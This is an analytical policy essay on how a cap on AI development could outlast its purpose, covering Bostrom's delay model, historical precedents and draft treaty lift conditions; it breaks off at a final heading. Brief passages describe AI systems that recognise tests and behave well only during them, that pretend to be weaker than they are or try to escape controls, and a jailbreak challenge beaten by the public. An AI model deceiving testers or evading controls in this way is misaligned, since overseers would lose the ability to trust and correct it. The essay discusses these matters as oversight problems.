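The case for testing drugs is as good as it was in 1962, since companies still develop many that don't work. But some rules have outlasted their reasons, and others, such as the exclusion of women from trials, were broader than their reasons from the start. Most critics of the FDA want different standards, and few want to abolish approval.

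The third check is whether the restriction itself held the technology back, and it partly did. New drugs became scarcer in Britain too, but their number fell more steeply in the United States, where patients waited years for medicines that already existed elsewhere. Companies had already developed those medicines, so cost and demand can't explain the whole delay.

Drug approval is most informative about the fourth check, because Congress changed who had to act. Before 1962, a company could sell its drug if the FDA didn't respond within 60 days. Afterwards, the company had to wait for the FDA's approval. The deadlines introduced in 1992 didn't change that default, since the agency can meet a deadline by refusing a drug or asking for more data. They still cut the median wait by about half, because officials now faced consequences for answering late and had the staff to answer sooner.

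## Estimating the loss if a cap is never lifted

The precedents don't show how likely a temporary cap on AI is to become permanent, but a drafter can ask how high that chance could be before the cap did more harm than good. If that threshold is 50 percent, permanence is a minor worry, but if it is 5 percent, nobody should adopt a cap without strong reasons to think it will end.

The calculation below counts only the interests of people now alive, who would miss out on the cures if the cap stayed. It leaves out the future generations who would never exist if AI killed everyone, so it probably makes caps look worse than a fuller calculation would.

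### Bostrom's model of the best delay

Bostrom compares launch dates for superintelligence by how many more years an average person alive today could expect to live. Without superintelligence, he puts this at 40 years, or a yearly death rate (m₀) of 1/40. If superintelligence arrives and goes well, he supposes medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That rate (m₁) is about 1/1400, so people could expect to live another 1,400 years. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. The chance of this is p₀ today, and safety research reduces it at a rate r.

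If developers wait t years, the expected number of remaining years is:

E(t) = [1 − exp(−m₀t)]/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × [1 − p₀ exp(−rt)]/m₁

The first term is the time people live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. The total is highest at:

Best delay = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

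If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls each year by 20 percent of what remains, r is −ln(0.8), or about 0.223. The expression in brackets is then 2.04, and the best delay is about 3.2 years, by which time the risk is just under 10 percent. Another year of research would remove about two more percentage points, roughly what people would lose through ordinary deaths in that year.

Very slow and very fast research both favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 20 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if research cuts the risk by more than about 9 percent a year. If research cuts it by 90 percent a year, the best wait is only 1.3 years, because the work is soon done. Long waits make sense when the risk starts high and falls slowly. For example, a risk of 80 percent that falls by 10 percent a year justifies a wait of almost 14 years.

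In the model, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches a fixed level, just under 10 percent in the example. One reader objected that each new generation could redo the calculation and postpone the launch again, but this level is the same whoever is alive. If a cap lasts beyond that point, the cause is something the model leaves out, such as politics or a mistaken estimate of the risk.

### Adding the chance that the cap stays

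Bostrom's formula assumes that the wait ends on time. The extension here is new, and is not his. It adds a chance, e, that a cap meant to last T years is never lifted, in which case people get only their ordinary 40 years. With p(T) as the risk that remains after T years:

Value of the cap = (1 − e) × {[1 − exp(−m₀T)]/m₀ + exp(−m₀T) × [1 − p(T)]/m₁} + e/m₀

If launching at once carries a 20 percent risk, it gives 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 expected years. If a five-year cap gives researchers time to cut the risk to 5 percent and is certain to end, it gives 4.7 years during the wait and about 1,174 afterwards, or 1,178 in total. People therefore gain 58 expected years if the cap ends on time and lose 1,080 if it never ends. The cap stops being worthwhile once e, the chance that it never ends, exceeds about 5 percent.

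A higher initial risk changes the result a great deal. If launching at once carries a 50 percent risk, it gives only 700 expected years, and a cap that cuts this risk to 5 percent is worth having unless e exceeds about 42 percent. If research only cuts the risk to a quarter of its starting level, as in the first example, the threshold is 37 percent. People may therefore disagree about whether to accept some chance of a permanent cap because they disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is. Barnett's range of 10 to 50 percent can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't measure e.

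### How much the medical gain matters

These thresholds depend heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. In reply to a critic, Bostrom said that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate his point. He also considers a case in which superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to treat. The table gives the highest chance of permanence at which a five-year cap is still worthwhile.

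| Remaining life expectancy after a successful launch | Cap cuts risk from 20% to 5% | Cap cuts risk from 50% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 47% | Worthwhile even if permanent |
| 120 years | 14% | 69% |
| 200 years | 9% | 55% |
| 1,400 years | 5% | 42% |

With the smallest gain and a 50 percent risk, launching immediately gives 30 expected years, fewer than the 40 years people would have if nobody ever built superintelligence. A permanent cap would then be better than an immediate launch, though still worse than a cap that ended on time.

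Gains in lifespan beyond 1,400 years hardly change the threshold. Even if a successful launch made people immortal, the threshold for a 20 percent risk would fall only to 4.6 percent. Whether superintelligence would add decades or centuries to people's lives matters more in practice, but nobody knows which it would be.

Unequal access would have the same effect as a smaller gain. Some critics expect the rich to keep the best treatments for themselves. If only a tenth of people got the 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, the average would be 176 years and the threshold about 10 percent.

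Many people also care less about distant years, so Bostrom discounts future years in later versions of the model, typically at 3 percent a year. At that rate the threshold for a 20 percent risk rises from 5 to 19 percent, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. But if life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, a five-year cap isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to end, because it postpones the better life.

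### The model exaggerates deaths during a short cap

A constant death rate of 2.5 percent gives the right average lifespan but far too many deaths in the first few years. According to *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy*, 60.1 million people died in 2023, about 0.7 percent of the world's population. Most people alive today are young enough that their risk of dying is low now and will rise later.

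In the model, about 12 percent of people die during the five years before the launch, while at the 2023 death rate fewer than 4 percent would. The threshold rises from 5 to about 13 percent if we use the lower figure for the five years of the cap while still assuming people live another 40 years if it never ends. The best delay in the earlier example also rises from 3.2 years to more than eight. Cutting the 1,400 years to 120 would raise the threshold about as much, but this correction is based on counted deaths instead of guesses about future medicine.

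### How fast safety research works

Every threshold depends on how much risk the cap removes. If five years of research only halved the risk, from 20 to 10 percent, even a cap that was certain to end would give people about 1,117 expected years, slightly fewer than launching at once.

The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan models an AI company using judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, if the company devoted all its computing power to safety research, the monthly danger from a system of given ability would halve every 2.9 months. At the 20 percent a year used in the example above, halving the risk takes about three years. With Gan's rate in Bostrom's formula, the best delay for a 20 percent risk would be about 13 months. The two models don't measure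 danger quite the same way, but the more than tenfold gap between the two rates shows how little anyone knows about r.

The timing of a cap may also affect how fast risk falls. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers have a finished system to study, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. He therefore favours moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and pausing briefly before its full release, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A cap at human level stops development before that point. If he is right, five years under such a cap would remove less risk than a five-year pause later.

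AI can also be dangerous during the wait. Gan notes that a pause avoids the danger of building a stronger system but not the danger of running the ones that already exist. If existing systems had a 0.5 percent chance each year of killing everyone, the threshold in the main example would fall from 5 to under 3 percent. (This assumes that a successful launch would end the danger.)

### What people would still get under a cap

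Under the formula, people live 40 more years if the cap is permanent, with no health gains from capped AI. One commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper complained that it presents a "terribly false dichotomy" between superintelligence and no hope of great progress. Capped systems could still help design drugs and run laboratories, and people could still improve how they use them.

How far this changes the result depends on how many years of life superintelligence would have given people. If it would have given them 1,400, even doubling remaining life expectancy to 80 years under the cap raises the threshold only from 5.1 to 5.3 percent. If superintelligence would have given them only 60, capped AI could make up much of the loss. Once capped AI supplied eight of the 20 extra years, a permanent cap would be as good as launching at once with a 20 percent risk.

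The loss therefore depends partly on where drafters set the limit. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom describes Amodei's hope that a "country of geniuses in a data center" could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. If each of those geniuses were about as able as a top human scientist, a cap at the upper end of human ability might permit them. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would not, because such systems could also automate AI research. The stricter limit gives more protection against an accidental leap to superintelligence, but people would lose more if it became permanent.

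Medicine would also advance without much help from AI, but at the usual pace this would barely change the threshold. Longevity Alliance's *Global life expectancy is rising once again* (2024) quotes a United Nations projection that life expectancy at birth will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to about 77.4 in 2054. Four more years of life expectancy under a permanent cap would change the threshold by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even slow gains can stall, and WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) reports that they have not fully recovered since the Covid-19 pandemic.

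An effective treatment for ageing would greatly reduce the loss from a permanent cap. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people now alive could expect to live to see it. Critics complained that he never estimates how likely such a treatment is, although he accepts that it would change his conclusions. He replied that progress on ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason to start any pause as late as possible. He also doubts that deaths would fall quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people.

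### Renewal one term at a time

A cap could also last for decades without anyone deciding to make it permanent. Suppose a legislature adopts a five-year cap and, at the end of each term, renews it for another five years with probability q. The expected number of terms is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), so the cap lasts 5/(1 − q) years on average. That is 10 years if q is 0.5 and 50 years if q is 0.9.

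Individual caps could last much longer or shorter than the average. At q = 0.9, just over half would end within 35 years, but about a third would still be in force after 50. Uncertainty about q also raises the expected length. A drafter who thinks q is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 should expect the cap to last 30 years, midway between 10 and 50, rather than the 17 years calculated from the average q of 0.7.

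In the main example, launching at once carries a 20 percent risk, and the first term of the cap cuts it to 5 percent. The cap stops being worthwhile once q exceeds about 32 percent, which corresponds to an average length of just over seven years. If researchers kept cutting the risk to a quarter of its previous level in every later term, the limit on q would rise only to 37 percent. Later terms help so little because the first has already removed most of the danger, while people go on dying at the same rate.

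Real renewals are not independent events with a fixed probability q. Congress has renewed the Dickey-Wicker rider on embryo research about thirty times. If each renewal had a 90 percent chance, the chance of thirty in a row would be only about 4 percent. Either the yearly chance was much closer to 100 percent, or each renewal made the next one easier. If renewals of an AI cap would also get easier over time, 5/(1 − q), with q set to the chance of the first renewal, is a minimum.

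### Whether "never" is the right word

Most restrictions that outlast their purpose eventually end, so the value of e depends on what counts as permanent. The five-year cap in the main example would still be worthwhile if the chance of it lasting 20 years instead were below about 16 percent. The threshold falls to just under 8 percent for a 50-year delay and below 6 percent for a century. At the model's death rate, about 70 percent of people now alive would die during a 50-year delay, so for them it would be the same as a permanent cap.

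Short overruns are much easier to accept than permanent caps. A five-year cap that ran for eleven years could meet Barnett's definition of an indefinite pause, but in the main example the cap would still be worthwhile if the chance of that outcome was below 37 percent. A drafter who treats every overrun as permanent will reject caps that would have done more good than harm.

A long cap might also end because somebody broke it. If that happened after 20 years and a developer then launched a system with the original 20 percent risk, people would have lost 20 years and gained no safety. The threshold would be 12 percent instead of 16.

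The formula also assumes that the cap is just as likely to stay when superintelligence has become safe as when it hasn't. If officials can tell the difference at all, the formula overstates the loss. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the system would still kill everyone after five years of research, and officials keep the cap permanently in exactly those cases. The cap would then give about 1,180 expected years, slightly more than the 1,178 from a cap that always ends on time. So e should be the chance that a cap stays after it has become safe to lift.

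### Objections to the framework

Critics object most strongly to counting only people now alive. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think ethics is only about the interests of living people, and that his earlier work dealt mainly with future generations. But he thinks governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than all possible future people. Habryka answered that almost any politician would be horrified by the end of humanity, even if everyone now alive lived out a happy life.

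Habryka is right that a government shouldn't decide to launch superintelligence on this basis alone. But the objection to a permanent cap is usually that living patients would miss out on cures, so a calculation limited to living people tests it fairly. Including future generations would make both extinction and a permanent cap look worse. Under a cap, those generations would also miss the benefits, but they would at least exist.

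The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that, besides years of healthy life, living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel out. His answer covers affection between people now alive but not the wish that humanity should continue.

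Haggstrom, a mathematician, adds that the paper ignores consent. He thinks that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000, and that nobody should build superintelligence without the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that the analysis can inform the choice no matter who makes it. Haggstrom's demand is reasonable, but it doesn't settle what to do about a cap that has outlived its purpose. A government that keeps such a cap also makes a choice for people who never agreed to it, including patients who would gladly take the risk.

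Critics also attacked the simplest version of the model, in which launching at once is better than never launching if the risk is below 97 percent. In expected years, that is equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that a gain in life expectancy doesn't by itself make such a risk acceptable, and advised readers not to fixate on exact numbers. Another critic pointed out that death isn't the worst outcome, since a few people in control of superintelligence could enslave everyone else. The model omits this outcome, and including it would strengthen the case for a cap.

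People who care even a little about future generations could accept a longer wait for AI and a greater chance that a cap is never lifted. An earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, suggested that selfish people should accept larger gambles with AI than would be rational for humanity as a whole. One of Bostrom's readers tested his figures by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the acceptable wait grew from eight months to 11 years. In the example of the five-year cap, people willing to give up a tenth of their 1,120 expected years could accept about a 15 percent chance that the cap becomes permanent, instead of 5 percent.

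## Writing the condition for lifting a cap

The wording of the condition for lifting an AI cap can greatly affect the chance that the cap stays after it has become safe to lift. Two American restrictions from the 1970s show how a badly chosen test can keep a rule in place for decades.

### A condition that only somebody else could meet

In 1976 California amended the 1974 law that set up its Energy Commission, according to *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026), a report from the Independent Institute, a think tank that opposes the resulting restriction on nuclear power. The amendment, which LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* reproduces, bars new nuclear plants until the commission finds that a demonstrated technology for disposing of high-level waste exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The commission must then report its finding to the legislature. It can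 start certifying plants 100 legislative days later unless either house votes to reject the finding.

The procedure at the end is well drafted. It names who decides, sets a deadline and settles what happens if the legislature does nothing. But the commission can't start it until a federal agency has approved a disposal method. In 1978 the commission found that no method qualified, and it would have to find the same today.

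The federal government was never obliged to give California an approval. Congress promised in 1982 that the Energy Department would start collecting spent fuel from utilities by 1998, and in 1987 it chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study. But Nevada fought the project, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. The government has since paid utilities billions of dollars in damages for fuel it failed to collect, but nobody can make it open a repository so that California can build reactors. Federal officials lose nothing while the state's ban continues. Finland has built a repository, but that doesn't lift the ban because California's law requires approval from a US agency.

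The law gives nobody a way to ask whether another solution, such as keeping the fuel in steel and concrete casks, would be good enough. Its defenders can still say that it is working, because California didn't want more waste without a place to dispose of it, and there still isn't one. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because it accepted that the state was worried about the cost of unsolved disposal.

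The Department of Energy counts 16 states that have restricted nuclear power since the 1970s, many of which required a permanent waste disposal site first. The federal government has never opened one, so the states that ended these restrictions did it by changing the law. Wisconsin was the first, in 2016, and almost half of the states with restrictions have now removed them, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which attributes the shift to rising demand for electricity, climate goals and the hope of new jobs. Kentucky dropped its requirement for a permanent disposal plan in 2017. New Jersey made a similar change in April 2026, and officials there can now approve a plant if it stores its waste safely under federal rules, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Gov. Sherrill, PSEG CEO talk N.J. nuclear expansion*.

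The governor of Illinois vetoed a repeal of the state's moratorium on new nuclear reactors in August 2023 because he expected large reactors to need expensive bailouts. He allowed small reactors later that year and then signed a full repeal, which took effect in June 2026 (American Nuclear Society's *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors*). Other states have reconsidered their bans and kept them. A study for Hawaii advised the state to keep its ban, Canary Media reports. World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear* lists eight states with long-standing moratoria, including California, where a legislator proposed an exception for advanced reactors in February 2026.

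Wisconsin, Kentucky, Illinois and New Jersey each took more than thirty years to change their laws. The delay probably blocked few plants, since utilities hardly wanted any for most of that time. But legislators ended these restrictions when they wanted reactors again, and the condition played no part. The waste problem was no closer to a permanent solution.

### A speed limit for a noise problem

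An aircraft that flies faster than sound trails shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government flew military jets over Oklahoma City for six months to find out whether residents would get used to the booms. By the end, about a quarter said they could never learn to live with them. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land.

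The rule limited speed, although the harm was noise. This made little difference at first, because every supersonic airliner was loud and speed is much easier to check. Later, engineers worked out how to shape an aircraft so that its shock waves reach the ground as a soft thump. They also found that a pilot flying only slightly faster than sound at high altitude can make the boom bend upwards before it reaches anyone. But the rule still banned supersonic flight, even if nobody on the ground could hear it. A manufacturer that solved the noise problem would also have to persuade the FAA to rewrite the rule, so it had less reason to spend money on a solution.

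In 2018 Congress told the FAA to review the ban on civil supersonic flight over land every two years, but it set no noise level that would end the ban. In January 2025 Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound over California without an audible boom on the ground. On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days, by early December 2025, and to adopt an interim noise standard. The order did not itself repeal the ban, because the FAA has to change its regulations through rulemaking. The FAA has until 6 December 2026 to propose a permanent noise standard and until June 2027 to finish it, 54 years after the ban began.

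The ban wasn't the only obstacle to supersonic travel. Concorde burned a lot of fuel per passenger. In January 1973, three months before the ban took effect, Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy the plane, though they knew the ban was coming.

A limit on training computation resembles the speed limit, because it uses the number of operations as a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Better algorithms could make a system below the limit more dangerous than the drafters expected, and better safety methods could make a system above it harmless. A drafter who has to limit a proxy can still base the lift condition on the real harm. For example, the FAA could have banned supersonic flight over land except by aircraft whose boom stayed below a stated loudness. Manufacturers would then have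 known in 1973 what they had to achieve.

### Finke's tests for a condition

Proposals for an AI cap usually describe the restrictions in detail but include little about how they would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) concentrates on the ending. In its scenario, the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training computation, while a few countries outside the agreement have some ability to build advanced AI. Members would raise the limit in steps, and a high enough limit would amount to ending the agreement.

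Finke looked for models in earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None sets criteria for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose. Most let a single unhappy member leave. For example, the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences had no end date, but either side could withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, as the United States did in 2002. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was to run at least until the end of 1936, and any member could end it with two years' notice, which Japan gave in 1934.

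The negotiators had little reason to describe when the danger would be over, because research doesn't make nuclear warheads or anthrax safe. People who call an AI cap temporary are promising that the danger from AI will end, and they have hardly any treaties to copy.

Finke proposes four tests for a condition:

- Accuracy: members meet the condition only when the risk really has fallen, even though companies will look for cheap ways to satisfy it and opponents of AI may try to block it.
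- Verifiability: members can all tell whether they have met it.
- Sovereignty: governments keep enough freedom that they would rather stay in the agreement than cheat.
- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Accuracy and verifiability often conflict. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but a date doesn't measure the risk. A condition like "alignment is solved" describes what matters, but people could argue forever about whether it had been met. The table gives Finke's ratings.

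| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
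| Conditions written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and some look generous. Finke rates a condition based on AI incidents highly for verifiability, while accepting that it can be unclear whether a system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also stage an incident. Several years with few or no incidents under a cap would show that capped systems are fairly safe, but would be weak evidence about the safety of stronger ones.

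Only "progress in preparedness", which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to put into words. Finke describes one experiment that could serve as a model. A developer paid outsiders to try to trick an AI system into giving harmful answers, and after about 3,000 hours nobody had beaten all ten test cases. The developer then opened a similar challenge to the public, and several people beat every case within five days. If the paid test had been the condition for lifting a cap, the developer would have met it with a system that wasn't secure.

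A council of experts could judge preparedness instead. Finke considers asking it to estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments might refuse to be bound by the estimate, because they could disagree with the council about which dangers matter or how much risk to accept. Alternatively, the council could judge whether researchers had solved narrower problems that members had listed in advance, much as mathematicians judge solutions to the Millennium Prize Problems. That would be easier to check, but the list might omit the most important problem, and researchers could then solve everything on it without addressing that problem.

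Finke recommends leaving the choice of condition until later. The cap would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering loss of human control over AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. The members would have to agree to these conditions. If they hadn't after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also leave at four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. The notice period is four months because the fastest construction of a large AI data center so far took about that long.

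The model for this is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before deciding what to restrict. Two years later they adopted binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would impose the restrictions at once and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

In five years, drafters would know far more about AI, which is a good reason to wait. But the paper can't rate this option for accuracy or verifiability, because nobody knows what the organisation would propose. The option's default also rewards obstruction, because a government that wanted the cap gone could reject every proposed condition, refuse the two-year extension and wait for the agreement to end. Finke suggests that the agreement of some members might be enough, which would make obstruction harder, but a large country might then refuse to join.

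### What current proposals would require

The October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that is "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin). Both are sensible goals, but they are hard to verify because the statement names nobody to decide whether scientists agree. If 70 percent of AI researchers thought superintelligence could be built safely and 30 percent expected extinction, one side would call that a consensus and the other would call lifting the prohibition reckless. The answer would also depend on whether a survey covered all computer scientists or only alignment specialists, and whether it included employees of AI companies.

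Public support is easier to measure, but it is a weaker indicator of safety. A poll the institute published with the statement found that 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll shows support for the prohibition, but not how many people would have to change their minds, or in which countries, before the institute accepted that the public had agreed.

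The words "not lifted before" create another problem. They forbid lifting the prohibition until scientists and the public agree, but they don't require anybody to lift it then. Even signatories interpret the statement differently. Stuart Russell denies that it is a ban, but another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it one and contrasts it with the temporary pause that campaigners wanted in 2023. A one-sentence public appeal can leave such questions open, but if a law copied its wording, courts would have to settle them.

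The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is far more detailed. In a version published in 2026, Scher and colleagues say it describes how the prohibition in the October statement could work in practice. They suggest possible conditions for lifting the prohibition: a field of alignment research with a record of solving problems over several years, consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global AI project under international monitoring. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

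These suggestions appear in the commentary. The articles of the agreement, which would bind governments, contain no condition for lifting the cap, and the agreement has no end date. The articles do allow a technical body to propose changes to the limits on training, and an executive council can veto them. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* suggests that it may never have other members. Amendments to the agreement itself need the consent of the whole council. If its members disagree, the existing rules stay.

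The same procedure makes it easier to tighten the limits than to loosen them. If waiting would be a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change a limit for thirty days without the council's approval, but could hardly use that power to raise one. This imbalance is deliberate, because Scher and colleagues want the agreement to withstand short-term pressure for weaker rules. It also allows either the United States or China to keep the cap in place forever, for any reason. A government that was behind in AI, for example, might prefer a permanent cap to a race it expected to lose.

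MIRI's own drafts set different defaults for when a regulator doesn't respond. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under that version, a council of fifteen countries would decide most questions by majority vote. Developers could start a medium-sized training run if the international agency didn't respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend that period as often as it liked. The later draft requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Congress made much the same change to drug approval in 1962. Requiring explicit approval protects better against an overlooked danger, but it also lets an inspector stop a project by doing nothing.

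The campaign group PauseAI would set a stricter test. Under the October 2024 version of its proposal, an international agency could allow the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety "can be guaranteed" (PauseAI (2024)). Unlike the October 2025 statement, the proposal specifies who would decide. PauseAI also accepts that the cap might be permanent, because if alignment turns out to be impossible, nobody should ever train such systems. That position is consistent for people who consider the danger extreme. But no regulator of aircraft or medicines requires safety to be guaranteed, and the proposal gives the agency no deadline for answering an application.

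### Deciding without proof

Barnett's strongest argument for expecting a long pause was that companies might have to prove their systems safe and could not do so. Ordinary testing shows why such proof is difficult. If a system behaves well in every one of 3 million independent trials, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about once in a million uses, but only if the trials resemble real use. A system that recognises tests and behaves well only during them could pass any number of trials without revealing what it does afterwards.

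Finke describes a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to extract the algorithms that a neural network has learned and prove mathematically that they meet a safety requirement. But Finke adds that many developers treat provably safe AI as out of reach. Even a valid proof would show only that the algorithms meet the requirement as written.

Critics of Barnett replied that lifting a pause needn't wait for proof of safety. Experts could conclude that certain kinds of AI were safe in certain situations, and governments could allow those uses while keeping the rest of the ban. The FDA makes such decisions about drugs, and scientists made them about recombinant DNA at Asilomar.

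A safety case is a common way to organise such a decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required one from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to identify possible accidents and show how it would prevent each one or limit the damage, and a regulator looks for gaps in the argument.

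In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer could make for an AI system's safety into four types. The developer can argue that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it if it tried, that it wouldn't try, or that other, trusted AI systems judge it to be safe. A regulator can match the evidence it demands to the system's abilities. Tests of ability may be enough for a weak system, but the developer of a stronger one might have to show that it fails to escape its controls even when a team instructs it to.

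Arguments that a system is too weak to do harm, or that outside controls would stop it, partly answer Barnett because they can work even if the system hides its intentions, though testers also have to check that it isn't pretending to be weaker than it is. But these arguments get harder to make as systems improve. Nobody could argue that a superintelligence is too weak to do harm, and few people would trust controls that a system much cleverer than their designers was trying to escape. The developer would then have to show that the system doesn't want to cause harm, or rely on other AI systems to judge it, and those systems might be hiding their intentions too. The reply to Barnett is therefore convincing for the first steps above a human-level cap and much weaker for the last one.

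An expert body could also make mistakes. Its members might become too cautious, for the same reasons as FDA officials, or too lenient, if most of them hoped to work for AI companies. Neither danger justifies requiring proof, because a body that needed proof before it could approve anything would have no real decision to make.

### Does the MIRI plan have an exit?

In late 2025, soon after MIRI published its draft, people who all wanted to slow AI down disagreed about how a halt should end. Some favoured a rival approach called Plan A, or controlled takeoff. Under it, governments would first take control of the race, then let developers build gradually stronger systems for as long as people could confidently control them, and use those systems to speed up safety research. Its supporters complained that the MIRI plan would stop AI without a good way to start it again.

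Defenders of the MIRI plan answered that it sets up an international body with the power to change the rules. Once researchers produced convincing safety cases, the body could approve them, and by then it would know far more than anyone does today. One defender thought any more specific exit plan would be fake precision. MIRI expects the halt to end. Scher and colleagues describe six stages, the last of which is the safe introduction of superintelligence, but they give it only one sentence.

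Plan A's supporters also objected that if the body started approving stronger systems based on safety cases, the world would be following Plan A, only later. They added that the MIRI draft could delay the evidence the body would be waiting for, because it restricts much AI research and keeps strong systems away from safety researchers. The defenders replied that researchers who needed more computing power could apply for it. The draft does allow the technical body to authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations, though here too either power could veto them.

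The critics are right that the agreement provides a way to change the rules but no test that would require a change, and no deadline for considering an application. The council must hold a review conference every three years, but the conference doesn't have to decide anything. The defenders are also right that a detailed test written in 2025 would probably have been a bad one. A drafter can accept both points by specifying who decides, how and by when, and letting the judges assess the technical evidence as it develops.

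### A worked redraft

Suppose a draft treaty contains this clause: "No one shall develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support." The clause doesn't specify who decides whether these conditions are met, what evidence they need, when they must decide, or what happens by default. The version below is one way to fill these gaps, and its numbers are only illustrative.

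1. No one may train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ operations. Members may raise this limit only in steps, and no step may be more than tenfold.
2. A panel of fifteen scientists decides on each step. The United States, China and the other members as a group appoint five each. No one may serve who has worked for an AI developer or owned shares in one during the past three years. A step needs ten votes.
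3. Any member may apply for a step by submitting a safety case. It must show that systems trained up to the new limit could not cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control, even if they tried to deceive their testers. A separate team, which the panel pays to find flaws, tries to refute the case.
4. The panel publishes its decision and reasons within 180 days. If it refuses, it must say what further evidence could change its mind.
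5. If the panel approves, the limit rises 90 days later unless the legislature of the United States or China votes to reject the step. If the panel refuses, the limit stays. If the panel misses its deadline, the limit stays and a reserve panel decides within another 90 days.

The panel replaces "scientific consensus". Any six members can block a step, so the five from one country can't block one alone. Clause 3 names the harm, which the FAA's speed limit didn't do. It also requires evidence that applicants can produce themselves, whereas a Californian utility could only wait for the federal government.

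The condition replaces "public support" with a vote by a legislature. As in the Californian procedure, the finding stands if the legislature does not act. The United States and China each keep a veto, as in the MIRI draft, but have to use it openly. In the United States, this would give elected representatives the last word. In China, where the legislature follows the Communist Party, it would show the government's consent more than the public's.

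If the panel doesn't respond, the limit isn't raised automatically, because a mistaken approval could be impossible to reverse. Instead, the decision passes to other people. A panel that refused every application could still keep the cap for as long as it liked, but it would have to publish a reason each time, so outsiders could at least see whether it kept changing its demands.

The redraft also stops working once systems are far more capable than people. No applicant could then honestly show that such a system would fail to escape if it tried, so clause 3 would block every further step. A drafter who wants the cap to end completely will need another test for that stage, and nobody can yet write a good one. Finke's approach fits this stage best. Under it, the treaty could instruct the panel to propose a test by a fixed date, while clauses 1 to 5 govern the earlier steps.

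## Setting an expiry date that works

Under the redrafted treaty, a panel could keep the cap in place indefinitely by refusing every application. With a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, supporters would have to win a new vote to keep the cap. But the cap could then lapse while stronger AI is still unsafe.

### Who has to persuade whom

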